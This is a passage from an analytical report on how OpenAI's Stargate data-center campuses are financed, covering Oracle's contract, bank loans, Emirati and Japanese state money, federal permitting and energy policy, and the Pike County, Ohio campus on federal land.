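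The campus is part of a larger site named after Lancium, an energy company that works with Crusoe on the power supply. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* also lists Lancium among the project's partners.

The $40 billion figure for chips is probably too high. Adding the $15 billion for buildings would bring Abilene's cost to about $55 billion, far more than Epoch AI's total of $31.2 billion. The Financial Times reported an order of 400,000 GB200 "superchips," each of which combines two AI processors with a general-purpose one. But Crusoe has disclosed 50,000 AI processors per building, so the eight buildings would hold 400,000 processors, or 200,000 superchips. Subtracting the cost of the buildings from Epoch AI's total leaves about $16 billion for chips and related equipment, or $40,000 per processor. The true figure could be anywhere between $16 billion and $40 billion, though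 the lower end fits the chip count better.

If OpenAI stops paying, Oracle loses first, because it still owes the owners rent for the rest of the 15 years and is left with chips that lose value quickly. It could look for another customer, and Microsoft's lease of the land next door suggests it would find one. That would be much harder if OpenAI failed because demand for AI had collapsed everywhere, since other tenants would be cutting back too.

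The owners and JPMorgan are at risk only if Oracle also stops paying. The owners' $5 billion would be lost first, so the buildings could fall in value by about a third before JPMorgan took a loss on its loans. No federal agency is an owner, lender, tenant or guarantor in this chain, so investors and lenders would bear any losses at Abilene.

### Borrowing for the other campuses

Shackelford and Port Washington have a similar arrangement, with Vantage as the developer and Oracle as the tenant. Banks arranged a syndicated loan of roughly $38 billion for the two sites, meaning that a group of lenders shares the amount. Developers usually draw this kind of loan in stages during construction, so the full $38 billion is committed, but only part of it can have been spent.

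The loan covers little more than the buildings and their power. Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* reported that Vantage priced the Shackelford campus at $25 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the finished site will cost $53 billion, so chips and other computing equipment would account for about $28 billion, which Oracle has to find separately.

SoftBank has relied heavily on debt. When it announced Stargate, it also agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI. Bisnow's *OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank* reported that this pledge had forced it to borrow more and sell assets. In April 2025, SoftBank said it expected to borrow its first $10 billion from the Japanese bank Mizuho and other lenders. The Wall Street Journal reported that SoftBank might cover only about a tenth of its Stargate funding with equity and the rest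 with debt or debt-like financing.

In Milam County, SoftBank owns the chips, and its subsidiary SB Energy develops and owns the campus. OpenAI signs a long lease and controls the design. Oladimeji (2026), in *SB Energy to Build and Operate OpenAI's 1.2GW Stargate Data Center*, reported that SoftBank and OpenAI would each invest $500 million in SB Energy. This is one of the few cases where OpenAI has committed its own cash to a company that builds the sites. The combined $1 billion is about 3% of what Epoch AI expects the Milam campus to cost.

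OpenAI's share could grow. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips* reported in December 2026 that the company was discussing putting about 300 megawatts of its custom-designed chips in a data center it will lease from SB Energy. If OpenAI pays for those chips itself, it will take on an expense that Oracle or SoftBank has covered elsewhere.

### Oracle's $300 billion contract

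The largest commitment in the program is OpenAI and Oracle's agreement for up to 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, announced in July 2025. The partners valued it at more than $300 billion over five years. Bisnow reported that OpenAI would pay more than $30 billion a year, starting within three years. Both figures can be right only if the annual payments rise well above $30 billion as more sites open or the contract runs for longer than five years.

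This is rent that OpenAI owes Oracle for computing power, and it must cover Oracle's chips, its leases, the electricity and a profit. Adding it to the cost of the data centers would count the same money twice. The Decoder reports that the two companies also share some of the construction risk, so both pay if delays or overruns raise the cost and both benefit if it falls.

Oracle has to spend most of the money before it receives the rent. It spent $55.7 billion on data centers in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, $5.7 billion more than it forecast, and planned to raise another $40 billion (Stan 2026, *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*). Those figures cover the whole company, including data centers for other customers.

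On 28 October 2026, Oracle promised investors that it would limit further sales of stock and bonds through fiscal 2030 to $20 billion, apart from refinancing old debt. It raised that amount within days. EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) reports that about $9.9 billion came from selling 86 million new shares at $116 each, and about $10.0 billion from notes due between 2029 and 2046. The notes pay between 7% and 8.65% a year, much more than investors would have accepted if they had believed that the Treasury backed Oracle's debt.

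On 20 November, Oracle posted that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI" and that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong. Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, noted that the post went up one minute after US markets closed and didn't identify the reports Oracle had in mind.

The plan can be "fully funded" without Oracle having all the cash because it includes vendor financing, in which suppliers let Oracle pay later or lend it the purchase price. It also includes customer prepayments and customer-supplied hardware, which reduce what Oracle has to pay up front. Oracle doesn't expect positive free cash flow (the cash left over after running the business and investing in it) until the second half of fiscal 2028, which begins in December 2027.

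The statement is still decent evidence, because Oracle is a listed company and could face lawsuits if it misled investors about something this important. Oracle also says in it that the money is supposed to come from shareholders, bondholders, suppliers and customers. The weak point is OpenAI, because Oracle's forecast of more than $30 billion in free cash flow for fiscal 2029 presumably depends on OpenAI paying its rent.

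### Were the doubters right?

Musk's claim, the night Stargate was announced, that the partners didn't have the money was mostly right about the joint venture. SoftBank had to borrow and sell assets, the $100 billion did not start flowing immediately, and the company never built data centers. Bloomberg's August 2025 report that the project hadn't started and had raised nothing toward its budget also described the company fairly. Bloomberg attributed the delay to uncertain markets, American trade policy and doubts about how to value AI hardware.

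Neither was a good guide to the program. By the time of Bloomberg's report, JPMorgan had made its loans for Abilene, Oracle had begun receiving chips there, and OpenAI had signed for another 4.5 gigawatts. Abilene is now nearly complete, and Oracle says that OpenAI trained its Astra-6 model there. Most of the money came from Oracle, banks, and developers few people had heard of in January 2025.

People can cite true facts and still wrongly conclude that Stargate collapsed, if they check only the joint venture, or that it is ahead of schedule, if they check only OpenAI's announcements. A tally of spending at named sites avoids both mistakes.

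### Money from Abu Dhabi

The government of the emirate of Abu Dhabi owns MGX, so the fund's $7 billion would be state money.

MGX's reported $7 billion pledge could change the classification if "government" meant any government. It is 13% of the $52 billion that the four funders reportedly promised, which is above the one-tenth threshold for a state-backed project, but only 7% of the first $100 billion and 1.4% of the full $500 billion. If the partners never paid their shares into the company, MGX has contributed close to nothing to it so far. MGX has no reported part in the separate deals that replaced the joint venture, but it has bought shares in OpenAI, so some Emirati money may still reach the data centers through the rent OpenAI pays.

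Foreign state capital, such as the Emirati money in Stargate, should have its own line. It doesn't count toward US state mobilization, but calling it "private" would be misleading. Abu Dhabi may want more than a financial return, such as access to American chips, and OpenAI and its partners are also building a Stargate campus in the UAE.

### Payers, amounts and stages

| Payer | What the money is for | Amount | Stage |
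|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank and OpenAI | Shares in Stargate LLC | $19 billion each | Announced, probably never paid |
| Oracle | Shares in Stargate LLC | $7 billion | Announced, probably never paid |
| MGX (foreign state capital) | Shares in Stargate LLC | $7 billion | Announced, probably never paid |
| Crusoe and Blue Owl | Abilene buildings | About $5 billion | Spent |
| JPMorgan | Loans for the Abilene buildings | $9.6 billion | Committed, and probably almost all spent |
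| Oracle | Chips for Abilene | $16 to 40 billion | Mostly spent |
| Bank syndicate | Loans for Shackelford and Port Washington | About $38 billion | Committed, partly spent |
| SoftBank and OpenAI | Investment in SB Energy | $500 million each | Committed |
| OpenAI | Computing power from Oracle | Over $300 billion | Committed, with payments due as sites open |
| US government | Direct federal outlay | None in these deals | None |

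The rows cannot be added into a total because OpenAI's $300 billion would repay much of what Oracle and the developers spend. The table omits Oracle's $20 billion raise because it helps fund purchases like the chips.

The last row is weaker evidence than an audit of federal spending. Federal money could have reached a supplier or a local utility through another program without appearing in Stargate's own financing. But it would have to exceed $3 billion to make up a tenth of the $31 billion cost of Abilene alone, and the owners' cash, JPMorgan's loans and Oracle's purchases already account for that whole cost.

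## What federal permitting and energy policy has done for Stargate

Since January 2025, two presidents and several federal agencies have tried to get AI data centers built faster. Most of their measures apply to any large developer, and very little seems to have reached the seven Stargate campuses described in the previous section. The exception is the newer campus in Pike County, Ohio, which has a federal lease and a listing under the FAST-41 permitting program.

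### Federal land

*Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), an order President Biden signed in his last week in office, gave the Defense and Energy departments until the end of February to find at least three sites each that companies could lease for a "frontier AI data center." The term meant a data center able to train models about as good as the best of their time. The departments were to hold a competition and name the winners by 30 June 2025. Ideally, construction would start by the beginning of 2026 and the sites would be fully operational by the end of 2027.

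Any private developer could apply, but winners would get land and no money. They would pay fair market rent, the cost of the agencies' environmental reviews, and the cost of any new power lines. The leases were also to require them to:

- obtain enough new clean power to match the data center's electricity use hour by hour;
- follow federal security standards, including for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model);
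- let the government's AI Safety Institute help evaluate the models they developed there;
- report who had invested in the project, and limit the role of investors the departments considered a security risk;
- offer the government the models for national security work, on terms at least as good as the market's.

This comes closer to government direction than anything in Trump's later orders on data centers. The investor rule might have affected a project with money from MGX, for example. But these terms wouldn't have amounted to compulsion, because a company could avoid them all by building on private land.

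Trump said at the Stargate event that he would keep Biden's order, but he revoked it on 23 July 2025, about three weeks after the deadline for naming winners. There is no sign that any Stargate developer had leased a site under it.

Trump dropped Biden's conditions but kept the idea of leasing federal land. On 3 April 2025, the Energy Department named 16 potential data center locations in *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025). The sites, listed in OK Energy Today's *Government identifies more data center sites* (2025), include national laboratories such as Oak Ridge and Argonne, and two former uranium plants at Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth, Ohio. The department also published a request for information to collect ideas from companies, with no awards attached. RCR Wireless' *Where are the 16 data center, AI infra federal sites?* describes this as an attempt to move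 faster than Biden had, though both plans had the same target of running data centers by the end of 2027.

Of the 16 sites on the list, only the Portsmouth plant in Pike County has become part of a Stargate campus. None of the seven earlier campuses is on the list.

### The July 2025 permitting order

Trump revoked Biden's order in one of his own, the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. To become a "qualifying project," which is what earns federal help, a data center has to meet only one of four conditions:

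1. Its main backer has committed at least $500 million.
2. It adds more than 100 megawatts of demand for electricity.
3. It protects national security.
4. The secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

Projects that supply data centers can qualify too, such as power lines, gas turbines and chip factories.

Abilene exceeds the power threshold 12 times over and the spending threshold about 60 times over, but practically every campus that Microsoft, Meta, Google or xAI announces also qualifies. The last two conditions leave more room for favoritism because officials decide who meets them. No Stargate project needs to meet them, though, and there is no public sign that one has received such a designation.

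Most of the order concerns environmental rules. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. Trump told agencies to find or create "categorical exclusions," types of action that normally don't need a full study. He also told the Environmental Protection Agency to help speed up permits by changing its rules on air, water and toxic substances, and to identify polluted former industrial sites that developers could reuse. The order also tells wildlife officials to review common construction activities once for the next ten years instead of for each project.

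Some of this could help campuses on private land, since the instruction to the Environmental Protection Agency covers "Federal and non-Federal lands." But new rules take time to write, and a developer benefits only if its project needed a permit those rules affect.

In the order, Trump also told the commerce secretary to launch an initiative of financial support, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy what a project produces. He did not attach a budget, and the whole order is subject to congressional appropriations. Enough of this support could make a project state-backed, so it matters whether any Stargate company has received it, which a later section covers.

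Under the order, when federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies are to presume that they don't control the project enough for the aid to require a NEPA review. Federal aid could therefore cover 40% of a project's cost, four times the one-tenth share that counts as state-backed here, and agencies would still presume that they lacked that control.

### How FAST-41 works

A large project can need permits from several federal agencies, each with its own forms and schedule. FAST-41, which Congress created in a 2015 transportation law, puts those permits on one public timetable. A body called the Permitting Council, made up of officials from the agencies involved, runs the program. For a data center under the July 2025 order, it works roughly like this:

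1. An agency identifies a qualifying project to the Permitting Council. (A developer can also apply to the program itself.)
2. The council's executive director can then designate it as a "transparency project." Its permits and their schedules go on a public website, the Permitting Dashboard.
3. If the project is eligible, the director helps to move it up to "covered project" status, which brings the program's full benefits. A covered project usually has to need a NEPA review and cost more than $200 million, though the council has other ways to admit large or complex ones.
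4. A lead agency draws up a single plan with the other agencies and sets a date for each decision.
5. The agencies have to meet those dates or explain publicly why they haven't.
6. Once an agency issues a final permit, opponents have two years to challenge it in court instead of the usual six.

FAST-41's shorter deadline for filing lawsuits is a legal advantage for the developer, but the rest of the program is mostly project management. It doesn't give the developer money or exempt it from any environmental law, and an agency can meet its deadline by refusing the permit.

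FAST-41 also can speed up only federal decisions. A data center on private land may need few or none, which would leave its timetable almost empty. Leasing federal land is itself a federal decision and can trigger NEPA and other reviews. The program can therefore help much more in Pike County than in Abilene, but a Pike County listing partly remedies a problem that comes with using federal land.

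### The energy emergency and the coal plants

On 20 January 2025, the day before the Stargate event, Trump declared a national energy emergency. The White House's *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (2025) directs agencies to use any lawful emergency powers they have to speed up energy production and generation. It points them to the emergency procedures in the rules on building in wetlands and rivers and on protecting endangered species. An agency that thinks it needs to seize land or use the Defense Production Act must send the president a recommendation.

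This was probably what Trump had in mind when he offered to help Stargate through "emergency declarations." But the order doesn't mention data centers, only the energy needs of "the next generation of technology." Its definition of energy includes oil, gas, coal, uranium, geothermal heat and hydropower, but not solar or wind. A company building a gas pipeline to a Stargate campus could benefit if it needed one of the affected permits, but no such case is publicly known. Trump extended the emergency for another year in January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

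The Energy Department has used a different emergency power, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, much more forcefully. This section lets the department order power plants to keep running. The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close on 31 May 2025, but the department has blocked its closure seven times. The latest order runs from 15 November 2026 to 12 February 2027 (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter*, 2026). On 30 November the department issued another order for a coal plant in Florida (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida*, 2026).

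A federal appeals court ruled against the Energy Department in September 2026, finding no real emergency under the law. Daly (2026), in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*, reported that the department issued the November order anyway and asked the full court to rehear the case. Environmental groups put the cost to Midwestern families at more than $600,000 a day. That is about $320 million over the roughly 540 days since the first order, consistent with the plant owner's figure of more than $300 million in Walton (2026), *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*.

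These orders compel companies to run plants they wanted to close. They would count toward mobilization if officials issued them to supply Stargate, but the evidence for that is thin. The department says the orders are meant to prevent blackouts, and it cites last winter's storms. The Stargate campuses in Michigan and Wisconsin are on the same regional grid as Campbell, but the first order came months before OpenAI and its partners announced either campus. For now, the extra supply helps everyone on that grid, and the campuses may get a small share of the benefit once they open.

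### Connecting to the grid

A data center that needs as much electricity as a city may have to wait years to connect to the grid. The grid operator has to study whether its lines can carry the extra power, and someone has to pay for upgrades. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked federal regulators for a national rule to standardize and speed up this process for any user of 20 megawatts or more. His proposal would have made those users pay the full cost of the upgrades they need.

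On 18 June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large electricity users or propose better ones within 60 days. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* explains that the orders did not themselves change existing rules or impose immediate duties on individual customers. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, noted that FERC had stopped short of what the administration wanted.

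Little has changed in practice so far. In October FERC rejected most of a plan from PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, to cut power to large users that hadn't brought new generation to match their demand. FERC said the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The main grid operators filed new proposals on 16 November. PJM's would study large users and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

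A faster grid connection would be worth a lot to a Stargate developer, but about two-thirds of the capacity planned across the seven sites is outside the six regions that FERC's orders cover. That capacity is at the Abilene, Shackelford and Milam campuses, which are on the main Texas grid, and at a fourth campus in southern New Mexico. The orders do cover the Michigan, Wisconsin and Ohio sites, but FERC wanted to leave existing deals alone, so the orders may make little difference to a campus that already has a power contract.

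### A pledge to pay

In March 2026, OpenAI and Oracle signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, 2026). Under the pledge, companies agree to build, bring or buy the new power their data centers need, pay for the new lines and equipment, and keep paying whether or not they use the electricity (White House, *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, 2026). They also promise to hire and train local workers, and to share their backup generators in a shortage when they can.

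The Ratepayer Protection Pledge is a voluntary promise that nobody can enforce, though the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) calls it a guarantee that data centers won't raise household electricity costs. Boak and Daly (2026) report in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* that 23 governors and at least 187 companies had signed by late July, but they thought it was unclear whether consumers would save anything.

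If OpenAI and Oracle keep the pledge, they will pay costs that utilities might otherwise have spread across all their customers. A government quietly subsidizing data center power would have little reason to ask for this. The pledge is also weak evidence of federal direction, because the president asked the companies to accept terms and could not force them to.

### What changed at Abilene

Abilene is the best place to test what difference, if any, these federal actions made, because Crusoe began construction there on private land in mid-2024, while Biden was still president.

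| Federal action | Who can benefit | Likely effect at Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's land order | Winners of a competition for federal sites | None, because the land is private |
| List of 16 sites | Developers that lease Energy Department land | None, for the same reason |
| Energy emergency | Energy projects that need certain federal permits | Possibly faster permits for its power supply, but no known case |
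| July 2025 order and FAST-41 | Nearly all large AI data centers | Little, because construction was a year old |
| Orders to keep power plants open | Everyone on the affected grid | No known effect |
| FERC's orders on large users | Large users in six regions | None, because they don't cover the Texas grid |
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Households, if companies keep their promises | Possibly higher costs for OpenAI and Oracle |

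It seems that very little about Stargate would have been different without federal permitting and energy policy. Oracle was already receiving chips at Abilene by the time Trump's permitting order could have had any practical effect. An undisclosed federal permit for a pipeline or stream crossing may have come a few weeks sooner, but this would hardly change the conclusion.

The test is harder to apply to the later campuses. Their developers broke ground after Trump had made his position clear, and some may have committed money sooner because they expected Washington not to obstruct them. This is roughly Mowshowitz's point about permission, and it is plausible. But competitors of Oracle and SoftBank saw the same signals and also built very quickly. So even if federal policy raised spending on data centers in general, that would not show that the government had favored Stargate.

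Almost everything in the table is open to any developer of sufficient size. The main opportunities for favoritism are in decisions about a single project, such as who gets a lease on a federal site or which project an official designates as important to national security. Among the Stargate campuses, only Pike County is known to have benefited from such a decision. On permitting and energy policy alone, Abilene belongs in the "endorsed" category because it isn't known to have used any specific federal act, though tax relief could still change that classification.

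### What Washington can't approve

The president does not have the power to clear the way for every Stargate campus, and no federal permit can replace local approval. Cities, counties and townships decide what people can build on private land, and states regulate the utilities that sell the power. When Trump expanded the ratepayer pledge in July 2026, he told the governors and executives in the room, "You have to convince your community."

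On 3 November 2026, voters favored limiting data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to a count for the elections website Ballotpedia (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have helped or supported them. The approved measures included five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

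Nine of the 41 measures were only advisory, so the 40-to-1 result exaggerates how much power developers lost. It also isn't a fair sample of the country, because measures usually reach the ballot where people are already angry about a project. But the direction is hard to dispute, since all six local measures that voters decided earlier in 2026 had gone the same way.

Ohio, home to Lordstown and the Pike County campus, had 21 of the 41 measures. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, also cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. Several Ohio cities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. The federal order offers faster permits to data centers that add more than 100 megawatts, so a project large enough to qualify can be illegal in Defiance or Sunbury.

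This makes new Stargate campuses harder to place, though it doesn't close any that already have their approvals. It also limits what "facilitated" can mean in practice, because a developer may still lose a vote in a town of a few thousand people even if a federal agency finishes its review in record time.

### Is speed a subsidy?

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that faster permits are a form of public money, because time is extremely valuable to these companies. OpenAI's contract with Oracle is worth more than $30 billion a year for up to 4.5 gigawatts, or very roughly $6.7 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, a 1.2-gigawatt campus brings in about $670 million a month. If the government got such a campus open five months sooner, it would bring forward about $3.3 billion in rent. A grant of that size, slightly more than a tenth of what Abilene cost, would make the project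 state-backed.

The benefit would be much smaller than the rent, because Oracle has to pay for electricity and staff once a site is open and can postpone buying chips if it sees a delay coming. Still, an early permit can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and it would be wrong to treat it as worthless because the government paid no money.

But the government takes on none of a project's cost or risk by speeding up its own decision. If the campus fails, the investors and lenders lose as much as they would have after a slower decision. The size of the supposed subsidy also depends on how long the government would otherwise have taken, which nobody knows. If faster permits counted as a subsidy, a country that issued them quickly to everyone would appear to be subsidizing its entire construction industry.

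The subsidy argument is much stronger when fast access is scarce and one developer's gain is someone else's loss. If officials moved a Stargate campus to the front of the line for a grid connection or a gas turbine, another buyer would have to wait and would in effect be subsidizing Stargate. The coal plant orders show how this can happen with electricity, since customers pay to keep Campbell open whether or not they benefit. A Defense Production Act priority order for Stargate's equipment would go further and count as compulsion.

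There is no public evidence of such an order for any Stargate site. The faster permits come mostly from a general policy that Stargate's competitors can also use and that companies are free to ignore. This falls well short of mobilization, because a permit only lets a company build what it has already decided to build.

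## The Ohio campus on federal land

The PORTS-Pike campus in Pike County, Ohio, is the hardest part of Stargate to classify as private spending. The Energy Department leased some of the land to the developer, and two cabinet secretaries helped break ground. Most of the electricity is supposed to come from a power plant that Trump selected and Japan agreed to pay for. OpenAI signed its lease six months after officials announced the plant. Even so, private companies are due to pay for the data center and would bear nearly all of its losses. The power plant is much harder to call private, and it is the closest any part of Stargate has come to state mobilization.

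### From a gas plant to an OpenAI lease

On 17 February 2026, the Commerce Department announced a $33 billion, 9.2-gigawatt natural gas plant near Portsmouth, Ohio. It would be the largest gas plant in the country, according to Bloomberg's *Japan-Built Gas Plant Touted by Trump Would Be US's Largest* (2026). Power Magazine's *SB Energy Tapped for Proposed 9.2-GW Ohio Gas Power Plant* reported that officials presented the plant as the centerpiece of a trade deal with Japan. Under the deal, Japan had promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, and Trump had lowered tariffs on Japanese goods.

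The data center was added to the plan on 20 March, when the Energy and Commerce departments announced what they called a public-private partnership with SoftBank and AEP Ohio, an electric utility. SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary also building the Milam County campus, would build a 10-gigawatt data center at the Department of Energy's former uranium enrichment plant, with 10 gigawatts of new generation to supply it. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy and Power America's AI* (2026) gives the terms. Bill Fehrman, who runs AEP, said that without the partnership between the administration, SoftBank and his company, "this type of investment would not be possible." Nobody had publicly agreed to use the data center at that point, as Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026) noted.

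On 16 June, the campus gained FAST-41 coverage, which puts its federal permits on a public timetable. It was the first project in the program's category for high-performance computing, according to the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026).

OpenAI agreed on 17 August to lease about 8 gigawatts of IT power there for 20 years, out of the 10 gigawatts planned for the site. That is nearly ten times the IT power now running at Abilene. According to OpenAI (2026), SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center, and OpenAI will start paying only as completed capacity becomes available. On the same day, Nvidia agreed to supply all the computing equipment, invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and guarantee part of the value of the leases.

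### How much of the campus is on federal land

Most of the campus probably won't be on federal land, though many reports describe all of it as federal. The government owns about 3,700 acres at the old uranium plant, and an SB Energy affiliate called Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC has leased about 189 of them, according to the Department of Energy's *CX-270956* (2026). The department calls this "Batch 1" of a phased lease, so more could follow. The first phase of the data center, about 800 megawatts, is planned for the leased land.

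SB Energy's application for FAST-41 coverage, *Portsmouth Data Center*, puts the data center complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the federal site. On those figures, the federal lease is about 7% of the total. In a later filing for a stock market listing, SB Energy told investors that it expects to put a substantial majority of the 17 buildings on land the Energy Department doesn't own (Salley 2026, *Beyond the PORTS Fence*).

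The private acreage has changed several times. Forster (2026), in *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*, reported that an application to Ohio's environmental agency in May covered 1,016 acres, mostly farmland that SB Energy had options to buy. By November, SB Energy had cut the area in that application to under 500 acres. It still plans 10 gigawatts in the county, and it told Forster that the application doesn't cover the whole project.

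The FAST-41 listing also has less to do with federal land than it seems. SB Energy asked for help with an Army Corps of Engineers permit to disturb streams and wetlands on the private parcels, but not with any Energy Department permits.

The department's announcements and its record of the lease don't give the rent, but any discount would be too small to make the campus state-backed. News reports put the cost of the campus without chips at about $250 billion. For the land discount alone to reach a tenth of that, each of the 189 acres would have to be worth over $130 million. Even if the department gave SB Energy the entire 3,700-acre site for free, the land would need to be worth nearly $7 million an acre.

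The Energy Department says the federal lease also speeds up development. The site already has a water system and a history of heavy industry, so neighbors may object less to a data center there than on open farmland. The next section covers how the lease affects SB Energy's property taxes.

### Who pays for each part

| Part | Who pays | Amount | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal land | An SB Energy affiliate, as tenant | No published rent | 189 acres leased |
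| Site cleanup | The US government, with SB Energy to fund faster work | Billions of dollars so far from the government, and no published figure for SB Energy | Under way |
| Transmission lines and substations | SB Energy, with AEP Ohio building them | $4.2 billion | Announced, with state approval still needed |
| Gas power | Japan | $33.3 billion | Announced, with about $1.9 billion committed |
| Data center buildings | SB Energy and its lenders | Most of a reported $250 billion | Announced |
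| Chips | Probably OpenAI, perhaps with credit from Nvidia | Reportedly over $250 billion | Announced |
| Guarantee on the first 4.25 gigawatts | Nvidia | Up to $105 billion | Committed, with nothing paid |
| Shares in SB Energy | Nvidia | $1.5 billion | Committed |

The two largest figures come from Wall Street Journal and CNBC reports relayed in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026). One is a possible $250 billion loan for OpenAI's lease and some of the construction. The other is the total price, which chips could more than double to over $500 billion. That total works out to $50 billion per gigawatt, which matches OpenAI's own rule of thumb for Stargate but is nearly twice what Epoch AI's estimates for Abilene and Shackelford imply.

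SB Energy has committed to paying the $4.2 billion for transmission, which makes that money easier to classify. Department of Energy (2026), a fact sheet, reports this commitment, though it also describes the sum in one place as a joint investment by SB Energy and AEP Ohio. AEP Ohio also says the data center's owner will pay. The largest part of the project is a 765-kilovolt line roughly 50 miles long, the kind utilities normally build to carry the output of entire power stations.

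The cleanup is the only part on which the US government has clearly spent large sums. It has spent billions of dollars decontaminating the site and its hundreds of buildings, according to Reuters' *Japan's SoftBank and AEP strike public-private deal for Ohio natural gas power* (2026). That money shouldn't count as support for Stargate, because the demolition and cleanup began in 2011, long before anyone proposed a data center there, and the government would have had to clean up its uranium plant whoever used the land afterward.

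New cleanup spending could count if the department reordered the work to suit SB Energy and paid the extra cost itself. The department says the company will cover that cost, but its documents differ on how much. The fact sheet states that SB Energy "committed to paying for" the accelerated cleanup, while the Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026), published four days later, describes the company as "helping fund" it.

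### How the Japanese investment works

Japan and the United States set out the terms in a memorandum of understanding on strategic investments, which they signed in September 2025. An investment goes through these steps:

1. A committee whose chair is the US commerce secretary recommends a project. It first consults a second committee, which has members from both countries.
2. The US president selects the project.
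3. Japan gets at least 45 business days to send the money, in dollars, to an account chosen by the Investment Accelerator, an office in the Commerce Department.
4. The United States forms a new company to hold the investment. The US government, or someone it designates, manages that company.
5. The company divides the cash that the project generates between the two countries.

Japan can refuse to fund a project "in its sole discretion," but it would then lose the interest component of the returns on its investments until the United States had collected an extra amount equal to the money Japan withheld. Trump could also raise tariffs on Japanese goods. The Japan Times called this a "boomerang" clause. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said tariffs would go "back up" if Japan didn't abide by the terms, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Risks Tariffs Hike If It Shuns Trump Investment Picks* (2025).

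In the memorandum, the United States also says it intends, where feasible, to arrange federal land leases, water and power for the projects, find buyers for what they produce, and speed up their permits. The Pike County lease and FAST-41 listing closely resemble this promised help, but both concern the data center, and the memorandum covers only projects that Japan funds. The committee is supposed to favor Japanese suppliers where it can.

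The United States and Japan first share the cash equally, until each has received a set amount. For each year, that amount is one-twentieth of Japan's investment (or more, if the project has a life of under 20 years) plus interest on whatever Japan has not yet recovered. Only the cash beyond that goes 90% to the United States and 10% to Japan, though people often describe the returns as a whole that way.

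If Japan invested the full $33.3 billion in the gas plant at an agreed interest rate of 5%, its set amount for the first full year would be about $3.3 billion. The United States would get half of the early cash without investing any, and Japan would get the other half, so the plant would have to generate $6.7 billion for Japan to receive its full amount. Even if all 9.2 gigawatts ran around the clock, the plant would have to earn about $83 per megawatt-hour after fuel and all other costs. Wholesale electricity in the region has usually sold for less than that before any costs are deducted. The unpaid part carries over to later years, but Japan could easily wait a long time for its money or never recover all of it.

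### Whose money is it?

The first loan shows that the Japanese state backs nearly all of the $33.3 billion for the gas plant, although the Japanese companies and banks featured in most accounts make the money look private. On 17 April 2026, the Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC), a state-owned lender, agreed to lend about $630 million to Japan Invest 3 LLC, an American company it partly owns. Loans from private banks brought the total to about $1,885 million, according to JBIC's *Financing for Natural Gas Generation Project in United States* (2026). Nippon Export and Investment Insurance (NEXI), also state-owned, insures the private banks' portion. Reuters (2026) identified those banks as Japan's three largest.

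JBIC therefore lends a third directly, and another arm of the Japanese state bears the risk on the other two-thirds. Guarantees count in full under the rule used here, so the whole amount is foreign public money, like the Emirati money from MGX. It is only about 6% of the $33.3 billion. Jiji Press' *Japan's 3 Megabanks, JBIC to Provide 250 B. Yen for U.S. Projects* (2026) reported that the lenders expected to add more in stages.

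The United States directs this money more than it ever directed MGX's. When the two governments signed the memorandum, Lutnick wrote that Trump would "literally direct these investments," according to Fibre2Fashion. In its FAST-41 application, SB Energy described the gas plant as having been "awarded funding by the Department of Commerce," wording that suggests a federal grant. *New Documents Reveal Next Steps for U.S.-Japan Trade Deal*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, argued that Trump's order carrying out the agreement gives the US "persistent leverage" because he can amend it if Japan doesn't keep its commitments.

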